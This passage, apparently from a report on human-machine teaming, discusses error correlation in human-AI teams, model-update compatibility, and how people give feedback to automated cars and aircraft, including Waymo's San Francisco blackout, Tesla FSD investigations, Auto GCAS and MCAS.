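| Accuracy if they settle one in four correctly | 72% | 76% | 80% |

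Partners who make different errors can do better together than alone, but only if they can tell who is right when they disagree. Settling disagreements by tossing a coin leaves the pair at 80% accuracy, however different the partners are. If the person is usually persuaded by the wrong answer when the two disagree, a more different partner makes the result worse.

Correlation between a person's errors and a machine's also affects how confident the person should be when the two agree. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, 86% if the correlation is 0.5, and 80% if the errors are identical. Treating a machine with correlated errors as an independent second opinion is called correlation neglect, and it makes people too confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that, in its model, advice can't make a person worse off if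 they combine it perfectly with what they already know, so any loss must come from how they use it. Overlap between the advice and what they already know still reduces the benefit.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured such correlations in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They had 145 people and five neural networks sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. These figures describe the underlying confidence in each label, so they can't be put directly into the formula above, but they support the idea that people and machines tend to make different mistakes.

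A statistical model then combined each pair's answers, so nobody had to decide whom to believe. Steyvers and colleagues found that a mixed pair beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines only when the person and the machine were about equally accurate. Within that narrow range, adding a machine slightly less accurate than a person could still help more than adding a second person.

The model was also more accurate when it used each partner's confidence. For the most distorted photographs, it was right 63.6% of the time without confidence information. Adding people's ratings of low, medium or high confidence raised this to 68.6%, and adding the machine's confidence scores instead raised it to 70.7%. With both, plus a correction for the categories that each tended to confuse, it reached 74.8%. Confidence helps only if people and machines are right more often when they are more confident.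 *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* lists this property, called calibration, as the first requirement for a team to outperform both its members.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that good advice should be as independent as possible of the person's own judgement. This conflicts with training a machine to stay close to human behaviour.

### Knowing who is right

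In practice, a person usually sees the machine's answer and makes the final decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers.

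| | Experiments from 2020–2023 | Generative AI, as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with its better member | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

In both periods, people did better with machines than without them, but on average the better of the two working alone did better still. The second figure for generative AI comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the averages predict poorly how any particular team will do.

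In the 2024 analysis, teams outperformed the person when the person was better alone (+0.46), but did worse than the machine when the machine was better alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the machine 73% and the team 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the machine 73% and the team 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

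Arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose one partner is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, with independent errors. They disagree on 34% of questions, and the better partner is right in 27 of every 34 disagreements, or about 79%. The team can therefore beat 90% only if the person settles a larger share of the disagreements correctly. This threshold is the same whether the better partner is the person or the machine, but a person who is right 90% of the time is more likely to reach it than one who is right 70% of the time.

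People may also have had too little chance to learn when the machine was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which people found out whether an answer had been correct, and the typical experiment had 30 trials and no practice. When people received the machine's explanations without this feedback, teams did worse than their better member (−0.31). When people received both, teams tended to do better than that member (+0.30), although this estimate came from only 24 results and its margin of error included zero. No experiment gave feedback to only some participants, so the difference could have another cause.

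Conversation may be another way to find out who is right. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People were right 55.5% of the time alone. Working with GPT-4o, which was right 71% of the time by itself, raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B was right 39% of the time by itself but still raised their accuracy by 16 points. People improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone.

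Riedl and Weidmann contrast this with an older dataset in which 1,621 people received a recommendation and an explanation but could not reply. These human-machine teams achieved only 21–38% of the gain available from always choosing the right partner. They did worse than people alone on every question the machine got wrong.

The two datasets used different tasks and machines, so conversation may not be the whole reason for the difference. Both language models are well behind those available in late 2026. A stronger model makes fewer errors for a person to catch, and the person has to judge disagreements more accurately to improve on it.

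### When a better machine makes a worse team

Riedl and Weidmann also found that people who were better at working out what the model knew performed better when they worked with it, but not when they worked alone. What people learn about a model can become outdated when developers update it.

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this with an online game in which players checked boxes for defects. An assistant called Marvin labelled each box and was right 80% of the time. A player who accepted its label gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The player could instead have the box checked perfectly, for no gain or loss. Accepting every label therefore earned nothing on average, and players could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

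Suppose a player has learned this and accepts Marvin's label for 80 boxes out of 100, earning $3.20. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy to 85%, but all 15 errors are now among the boxes where the player trusts Marvin. If the player keeps accepting Marvin's labels for the same 80 boxes, 65 are right and 15 are wrong. The player gains $2.60, loses $2.40 and is left with 20 cents.

In the experiment, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 boxes. Players earned more when the update added no new kinds of error. When it added new kinds, they earned less than they would have with the old version, because they had to learn the new pattern of errors.

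Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example above, it is 65/80, or 0.81. They also trained ordinary prediction programs on 200 examples and again on 5,000. The second versions were more accurate, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Developers can raise the score by adding a training penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. Some increase in the score was possible with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility led to a larger loss.

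Language models have the same problem. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models 900 test questions, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 percentage points, but on 8.3% of those questions the success rate reliably fell by at least 20 points. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that, with one prompt, GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28.0% of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had got right, a compatibility score of 0.72.

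Neither study included people working with the models. Any harm to a team would depend on whether someone relied on the answers that got worse. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), teams usually recover as people relearn the system, but in medicine patients could be at risk in the meantime.

A machine is compatible if it behaves much as it did before, whether or not it behaves like the person using it. Marvin made decisions differently from its players, but they worked well with it because its mistakes followed a simple, stable rule. A machine can therefore make different mistakes from a person and still be predictable.

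### Testing a partnership

Before building a full system, a designer can check whether the machine should be similar to its users or different from them. If the machine is meant to teach or advise, the designer can compare its similarity judgements with those of its users and see whether users can follow its examples or suggestions.

If the machine is meant to catch errors, the designer can test the person and the machine separately on the same 200 cases. If each gets 40 wrong, they would both be wrong in about 8 cases if their errors were independent, and in all 40 if their errors were identical. An overlap of 24 means a correlation of 0.5 and a best possible combined accuracy of 88%. These are estimates from a small sample, and *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) identifies uncertainty as one possible reason that theoretical gains are hard to achieve in practice.

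The designer can then show the person new cases on which the two disagree, allowing as much time as the real job does, and count how many the person settles correctly. The team beats its better member only if it settles a larger share of these cases correctly than it would by always siding with that member. The share to beat is half if the two are equally accurate, and 79% in the earlier example of partners who are right 90% and 70% of the time.

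If the person falls short, making the machine more different won't help. Feedback on past cases might help, and so might giving each partner the parts of the task it does best. *AutoAnalysis* links this division of labour to better team performance, though the experiments behind that link also differed in other ways. The designer could also send disagreements to a slower, more reliable check, like the one in Marvin's game. If the two partners were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, that check would have to handle 32% of all cases.

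## Human feedback in driving

People give feedback to automated cars in several ways. Some watch recordings after a drive, some sit behind the wheel, some answer a car's requests from an office, and some influence how fast or gently it drives.

| Person | Signal | Timing | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller or rater | Names objects; scores possible paths | Hours or weeks later | Training and testing |
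| Supervising driver | Brakes, accelerates or steers | Usually within seconds of a problem | Prevents an error; may become training data |
| Remote assistant | Confirms, corrects or suggests a path | Seconds, if someone is free | Helps one stopped or uncertain car |
| Owner or passenger | Changes speed, complains, gives a rating | During or after the trip | Adjusts driving style |
| Driver sharing the wheel | Pushes with or against the car | Continuously | Sets the steering angle at once |

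### Rating recorded drives

Labellers and raters have the most time. They can replay a scene, pause it and ask a colleague. Labellers mark what was in it, such as a cyclist or a closed lane, and raters judge what the car should have done.

Scoring driving software by its distance from the path a recorded driver took can penalize safe choices. If the driver waited behind a cyclist, software that would have overtaken with plenty of room gets a lower score, although both choices were safe. To avoid this, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, had people rate possible paths through rare and difficult scenes that Waymo, an American robotaxi company, had recorded. They score software by how closely its path matches the highly rated ones.

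Raters cannot see how the cyclist would have reacted to being overtaken, because the recording shows only what followed the original driver's choice. They also cannot feel the braking. Feedback from people inside the car is therefore useful, but harder to interpret.

### Takeovers by ordinary drivers

The takeover methods described earlier, such as Proxy Value Propagation and H-DSAC, treat a takeover as evidence that the machine's action was worse than the person's. This assumption is reasonable for trained testers, whose job is to watch the car. The developer can tell them when to intervene and ask them afterwards why they did.

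Ordinary drivers often take over when nothing has gone wrong. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which drivers on real roads explained why they intervened. Their most common reason was wanting a different speed on an open road, for instance in a curve or near a new speed limit. Individual drivers were also inconsistent, intervening repeatedly in a few curves but not in similar ones.

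Drivers' corrections are also inaccurate, because people respond late and then often overreact. A driver who thinks the car has slowed too early may press the accelerator several times, and the car slows again after each press. The recording then shows a series of surges, although the driver wanted one smooth, later deceleration.

Software can try to separate preferences from mistakes, but mistakes are rare. Suppose drivers make two preference changes per trip and correct one dangerous mistake every 1,000 trips. If a classifier catches every dangerous mistake but mislabels 1% of the preference changes as mistakes, it will flag 21 events in 1,000 trips, 20 of them false alarms. Developers would still need people to review the flagged events, or have to wait until several drivers intervened at the same place.

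It is harder to find the times when a driver should have taken over but didn't. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) studied 290 occasions when drivers switched off Tesla's driver assistance on motorways. With the system on, drivers' glances away from the road were longer, and 22% of those down or towards the centre screen lasted more than two seconds.

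Drivers may need a while to take control from an automated car, even when they know a takeover is due. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at 70 miles per hour, with no emergency. They took about 2 to 26 seconds, in which a car at that speed travels about 60 to 800 metres. People respond faster in emergencies, so these times do not predict how quickly someone would brake to avoid a crash. But drivers differed so much that a single correction for reaction time will not suit all of them.

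### Investigations of supervised driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation covering about 2.88 million Teslas. The alleged violations in its notice, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), include driving through red lights. Carrier Management (2025) reported that NHTSA was reviewing 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction against a red light and then crashed.

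A second NHTSA investigation concerns whether drivers get enough warning. FSD relies on cameras, which glare and dust can impair. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or did not alert the driver to it, until immediately before the crash. Chakraborty (2026) reported in March that the agency had moved this investigation to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million vehicles, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for more information, including whether FSD alerts drivers in time to respond.

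These counts cannot show how often FSD makes such errors, because they do not include the distance the cars drove without incident. They do show a problem with using takeovers as the main source of feedback. A driver who relies on a warning that comes just before impact may not take over at all. A learning method that treats driving without a takeover as acceptable would then count the seconds before the crash as acceptable too, unless developers labelled them separately.

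### Remote assistance

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its operator employs people to help remotely. At Waymo, a car in an ambiguous situation sends a request, and a remote assistant answers a question or suggests a path. The car keeps control of the steering and brakes and can reject the suggestion. Assistants do not watch the cars between requests.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Roughly half of the assistants are in the Philippines. The typical one-way transmission delay is 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo added that assistants take seconds on average to answer a request, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone replies.

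Other companies differ on whether remote staff may drive a vehicle or only advise it. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, does not allow its remote staff to drive them, according to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Tesla lets remote staff drive a robotaxi at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Transmission delay matters much more for remote driving than for advice. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay, whereas a car waiting at a junction for permission to proceed does not move.

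Wrong advice can be dangerous even when it arrives quickly. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of an incident in which a Waymo passed a school bus displaying its stop sign after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The car was able to reject bad advice, but this did not prevent the error. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff help. Even that number would be hard to interpret without knowing how many requests the cars would have resolved unaided.

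A remote assistant's answer, like a takeover, becomes feedback only if the company uses it to change the software. Interiano writes that Aurora records remote sessions and reviews them to improve its product. The assistant helps one truck within seconds, but any benefit to Aurora's other trucks comes later.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and the delays added to congestion.

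Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing to California's transport regulator. Some traffic signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests rose well above their usual level, answers began to take longer, and cars waited at junctions for replies. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

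Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car, under the regulator's definition, could not proceed without outside help. One car could stop several times, so some news and city accounts were wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled cars. Some stops were in ordinary traffic jams or behind other stationary vehicles rather than at dark signals. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest.

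Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's coverage of a March 2026 city hearing (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). Since July 2026, a state law has required companies to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

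### Many cars, one question

On an ordinary day, self-driving cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked lorry or a flooded street. Their requests rarely arrive together, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. In a blackout, however, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at the same time.

A simplified example shows how fast this can overwhelm the staff. It uses Waymo's February 2026 figures of 70 assistants and 3,000 cars, but the request rates are invented. If each car sends one request an hour, the fleet sends 50 a minute. If each request takes 30 seconds to answer, 25 assistants are busy on average, and random variation will rarely push this above 40, so 70 assistants seem more than enough.

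Now suppose 800 of the cars are in a blackout and each sends a request after every three minutes of driving. The other 2,200 cars still occupy about 18 assistants, leaving 52 for the blackout. They can answer 104 requests a minute, but 800 moving cars would send 267. A queue builds until so many cars are standing still that the rest send only 104 requests a minute. At that point,

average wait = *N*/*X* − *Z*

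where *N* is the number of cars in the area, *X* is the number of answers per minute and *Z* is the number of minutes a car drives between requests. The wait is 800/104 − 3, or about 4.7 minutes, and around 490 of the 800 cars are stationary at any moment.

Doubling the staff assigned to the blackout would cut the wait to about 50 seconds, but the company would need 52 more trained people available at short notice. If each car instead needed help only once every ten minutes, the cars would send at most 80 requests a minute, and the original staff could keep up.

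Conditions on real streets are worse than this formula predicts, because the waiting cars get in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first, which is difficult when each request is handled separately. Blocked streets also lead to new requests and calls from emergency workers when staff are busiest.

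The cars' caution was therefore reasonable for a single car but harmful across a fleet. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo had set up the confirmation requests early in its deployment and acknowledged that it needed to adapt them to its current scale.

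Waymo's main remedy is to let staff answer the cars' shared question once, by marking a region as having a blackout. Staff can now do this, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), Waymo product director Chinmay Jain said that cars meeting dark traffic lights in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also added an automatic alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can respond sooner.

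This reduces the risk of delay but adds a risk that many cars make the same mistake. A remote assistant's wrong answer to one car may affect only that car, while a wrong message to a whole region could affect hundreds. Even a correct message about the power supply is not enough for a car to decide what to do at each junction, because police officers may be directing traffic there, as they were on 20 December. A car that asks fewer questions at dark junctions has to be better at recognising such exceptions by itself. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 30 November 2026) reported that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for two faults, one of which was failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

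Waymo's fleet had also grown by about half since February. The number of assistants does not have to grow as fast if cars need help less often, as Waymo says they do. But average demand is a poor guide to demand in the next blackout, when more cars could send the same question than in the last one.

### Learning a driver's preferred speed

Mistakes in learning from feedback matter less for driving style, because most disagreements are about comfort. Schwager and colleagues, most of whom work at Porsche, tested whether a car could learn its driver's preferred speed from use of the pedals and the cruise control lever.

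They started with a system like one already on sale, which controls speed but not steering. It uses a map to slow down for curves and drops in the speed limit. Drivers can override it, but it does not save their changes, so they have to repeat them on every trip.

The adaptive version adjusts the planned speed at each place where the driver intervened. It does not simply replay what the driver did, because the intervention was probably late and too strong. For a pedal press, the software makes two main corrections:

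- It stretches the intervention backwards by half its length, up to a limit of three seconds' travel. If the driver pressed the accelerator from 200 to 260 metres along the road, the change now starts at 170 metres.
- It averages the driver's speed with the planned speed and smooths the result. If the car planned 60 km/h and the driver chose 70, the next plan is about 65.

If the driver accelerates to 70 again on the next trip, the plan rises to about 67.5. Each repetition halves the remaining gap, so a single overreaction has a limited effect, but the plan eventually reflects a consistent preference. When the driver sets a speed with the lever, the software copies it directly because the driver has specified the exact speed.

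Forty-three regular users of driver assistance drove a 4.5-kilometre rural route in a moving simulator, first with the ordinary system and then with the adaptive one.

| Measure | Ordinary system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with speed, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of driving time with an intervention active | 54.7% | 23.0% |
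| Share with a pedal intervention | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share with a changed set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |

All these differences were statistically significant, and 40 of the 43 people preferred the adaptive system's speeds. However, everyone used the ordinary system first, which weakens the comparison because they had more practice on the route by the time they used the adaptive one. This order was hard to avoid in a one-hour session, since the adaptive system learned from interventions made with the ordinary one. A second group that used the ordinary system throughout would have shown how much practice alone changed the ratings.

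Set-speed interventions fell partly because of how they were counted. With the ordinary system, a driver who wanted to go 5 km/h faster had to request the change on each trip, and the whole stretch counted as an intervention. The adaptive system stored the change, and the researchers then counted only new changes. Drivers benefit from not having to repeat the request, but the software can store a change without inferring anything.

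Six people gave the adaptive system a lower general rating than the ordinary one. Several said they liked its speeds but did not understand why it chose them. The display might show a limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of something the driver had done earlier. Others had pressed a pedal by accident and found it irritating to undo what the car had learned. Schwager and colleagues suggest telling drivers that the system learns, explaining unexpected speeds on the display, and learning only from interventions that recur over several trips.

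Satisfaction also does not measure safety. The adaptive system could learn to exceed the speed limit, which the ordinary system never did. A designer would have to decide which preferences the car may learn, and a limit on learned speeds would be a simple first step.

### A car that drives like its owner

Most earlier attempts at personalisation recorded people driving and trained the car to imitate them. This assumes that people want to be driven the way they drive. Basu, Yang and colleagues tested the assumption in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017) and found that people tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own. The participants preferred the style they believed was theirs, but they drove more aggressively than they thought.

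If a designer had asked these people what they wanted, they would therefore have said "drive like me", but a car that did so would have been too aggressive for them. They may want the car to drive more cautiously than they do because drivers know when they are about to brake or turn, while passengers have to react. People may also trust themselves to handle a small gap more than they trust the car.

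Later evidence has not settled whether people prefer an automated car to drive as they do. Schwager and colleagues cite Ma and Zhang's 2021 study of fully automated vehicles as part of the work suggesting that they do. Basu and colleagues also found that preferences depended on the situation, so studies that use different roads and manoeuvres could reach different answers. For example, someone may want the car to match their own speed on an empty road but, in heavy traffic, to leave a larger gap than they normally would.

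Learning from interventions avoids choosing between the two theories. The car starts with a cautious plan, and the passenger changes only the parts they dislike during the ride. A person who drives at 90 km/h might raise the car's speed from 75 to 82 km/h and leave it there, whereas a car that imitated that person would go 90. The simulated cars described earlier, which stayed close to recorded human driving, would not solve this problem either, because they learned what other drivers do and not what this passenger finds comfortable.

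Here too, a driver who stops intervening is not necessarily satisfied, so the car could also ask for an occasional rating.

### Shared steering

In shared steering, the driver and the car apply force to the wheel at the same time, whereas in a takeover only one of them is in control. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2012) argue in *Haptic Shared Control* that sharing keeps drivers involved, because they can feel what the system is doing and overrule it by pushing harder.

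A simple model treats the car's motor and the driver's arms as two springs attached to the wheel. Each pulls towards its preferred angle, and the pull grows with the distance from it. Ignoring the forces from the tyres, the wheel settles at

θ = (*k*θ꜀ + *h*θₕ) / (*k* + *h*)

where θ꜀ is the car's preferred angle, θₕ is the driver's, and *k* and *h* are the stiffness of the motor and the arms. The resistance that the driver feels is

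torque = *kh*(θ꜀ − θₕ) / (*k* + *h*)

Suppose the car would turn the wheel 10° to take a bend and the driver would turn it 4°, perhaps because the driver prefers to start turning later. If the motor's stiffness *k* is 0.1 newton-metres per degree and the driver's stiffness *h* is 0.3, the wheel settles at 5.5° and the driver feels a pull of 0.45 newton-metres. If the designer triples the motor's stiffness, the wheel moves to 7° and the pull doubles to 0.9 newton-metres. If both would turn the wheel to the same angle, the driver feels no pull, however stiff the motor is.

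The driver may experience this pull as a fault even when the car's path and their own are both safe. A stronger motor keeps the car closer to its target path but makes it more tiring for the driver to steer a different one. Moving the target path towards the driver's reduces the resistance without weakening the motor, so the motor can still help when the driver makes a larger error.

The force on the wheel also gives the car continuous feedback, which it could use to learn the driver's preferred path. But the force depends on the driver's grip as well as on how far apart the two preferred paths are. In the example, a driver who relaxes until *h* is 0.05 feels only 0.2 newton-metres, and the wheel moves to 8°, although the preferred paths are as far apart as before. Software that used only the force would mistake the looser grip for closer agreement. To avoid this, it would need to estimate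 the grip as well, or compare the car's path with the one the driver takes when steering alone.

A system that has learned to follow the driver's path will offer little resistance if a tired driver drifts towards the edge of the lane. To avoid this, a designer can let the car adapt to the driver's habits near the middle of the lane and keep the force near the edge the same for everyone.

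## Human feedback in piloting

A car that needs help can stop and wait for it, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout, but an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air. Its pilot also has to control height as well as direction. Pilots have more training than drivers. They often have minutes to work through a problem at cruising height, but may have only a few seconds near the ground.

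Pilots' bodies can also mislead them. In a steady, level turn with 30° of bank, the forces press the pilot straight down into the seat at about 1.15 times normal weight, much as if the wings were level. The inner ear gradually stops sensing the turn. A pilot who cannot see the horizon may then feel that the wings are level while the aircraft spirals downwards. Pulling the nose up, the natural response to losing height, tightens the spiral. A takeover method such as Proxy Value Propagation would treat that pull as the correct action.

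### Accidents involving disorientation

*Spatial Disorientation in Fatal General Aviation Accidents (2003–2021)* (Baumgartner, Sigmon and colleagues, 2025) gives the official US figures. It is a report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying. General aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the armed forces, had 4,944 fatal accidents over those 19 years. Investigators mentioned disorientation in 367 of them, or 7.4%. These 367 accidents killed 741 people (384 pilots, 346 passengers and 11 people on the ground).

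The researchers found 390 accidents that involved disorientation, including those that killed nobody. Of these, 94% were fatal, compared with 19% of all general aviation accidents. The 94% leaves out pilots who became disoriented but recovered in time to avoid an accident, so it does not show that disorientation usually kills.

In 161 of the 367 fatal accidents, the pilot had planned to navigate by looking outside but flew into cloud or poor visibility. Of those 161 pilots, 127 were not qualified to fly on instruments alone. The share of fatal accidents involving disorientation has roughly halved since the early 1970s, when it was 15.6%, although it rose slightly between 2003 and 2021.

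The balancing assistants described earlier only advised a disoriented person. Fighter aircraft already carry a system that takes control.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on the US Air Force's F-16s in 2014. It is meant to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how a series of warning systems had not reduced the rate of these crashes in fighters. Pilots switched off systems that gave too many false alarms, and warnings could not help pilots who were unconscious.

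Auto GCAS locates the aircraft on a stored terrain map and continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. When that path touches the ground profile ahead, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

Its designers ranked three priorities, which Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list in order:

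1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Avoiding collisions comes last partly because pilots can switch the system off. If a cautious version prevented every such crash while switched on, but pilots switched it off for a tenth of their flying, it would prevent about 90% of crashes. A version that acted later and prevented 98% would prevent more crashes overall if pilots always left it on.

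The first priority also limits how the system can recover. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lists three requirements: the manoeuvre must not injure the pilot or overstress the airframe, must not put the aircraft out of control, and must let the pilot intervene.

#### Setting the moment of intervention

Researchers wanted to find out when an automatic recovery would annoy pilots, so they had pilots fly towards terrain at different speeds and angles and pull up by hand at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

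The pilots' choices made more sense when expressed as times than as heights. Niedober and colleagues report that pilots would accept an automatic recovery that started up to 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would clear the ground, but would find an earlier one a nuisance.

The example below shows why a fixed height would not work. It assumes flat ground and a speed of 200 metres per second, and leaves out the time needed to roll level and build up to 5g.

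| | 30° dive | 60° dive |
|---|---|---|
| Height needed for the pull-up | 135 m | 480 m |
| Height lost in 1.5 seconds | 150 m | 260 m |
| Earliest acceptable start | 285 m | 740 m |

A system that always acted at 500 metres would start 3.7 seconds before the last possible moment in the shallow dive, far too early for the pilot. In the steep dive, it would start about a tenth of a second before the last possible moment.

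The 1.5 seconds also gave the engineers an error budget. The map, the aircraft's estimated position and the predicted recovery path are all slightly inaccurate, so the system has to start a little early to be safe. If the errors add up to one second, it can start one second early without annoying the pilot. If they add up to two seconds, the engineers need a better map or model.

Engineers turned the pilots' timing into a fixed rule, so Auto GCAS uses human data but does not learn from the pilot during flight.

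#### Why pilots accepted it

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who said they trusted the system mainly because of its lack of false alarms. They also liked its manoeuvre because it was the one they had learned in training. However, the test pilots had seen the system work many times, so a squadron pilot might need longer to trust it.

The system makes the manoeuvre a pilot would make, when a pilot would make it, but relies on different information. It uses a map and navigation instruments, which keep working when the pilot's sense of balance fails. It can therefore act in a familiar way and still catch errors that the pilot cannot notice.

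A display shows two arrowheads that move toward each other as an automatic recovery approaches. The test pilots found this helpful, but Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could also use the display to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would. If they did, the system would contribute to some accidents while preventing others.

#### Its record

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported that Israel will fit the system to its F-16s and that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division repeated the higher count in December 2026.

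In one case, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up, and the student woke in time to pull harder. This case is easy to count as a save because the pilot was unconscious when the system acted. When a pilot is conscious, someone has to judge whether the pilot would have pulled up a moment later anyway.

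Air Combat Command reports that the development tests included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If each was an independent trial under realistic conditions, the true failure rate is probably below 0.2%. This is a different measure from the Air Force Research Laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, because the system could fail to start a recovery in some accidents.

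Auto GCAS reached the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy is set to begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, also moved an aircraft's controls without pilot input. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX because the new model's larger engines changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. MCAS was meant to make the plane handle like earlier 737s. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. It followed fixed rules and did not learn.

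On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor's reading was wrong. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain used a switch on the control column to bring it back up. The switch stopped MCAS, but five seconds after the captain released it, MCAS could act again because the reading was still wrong. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

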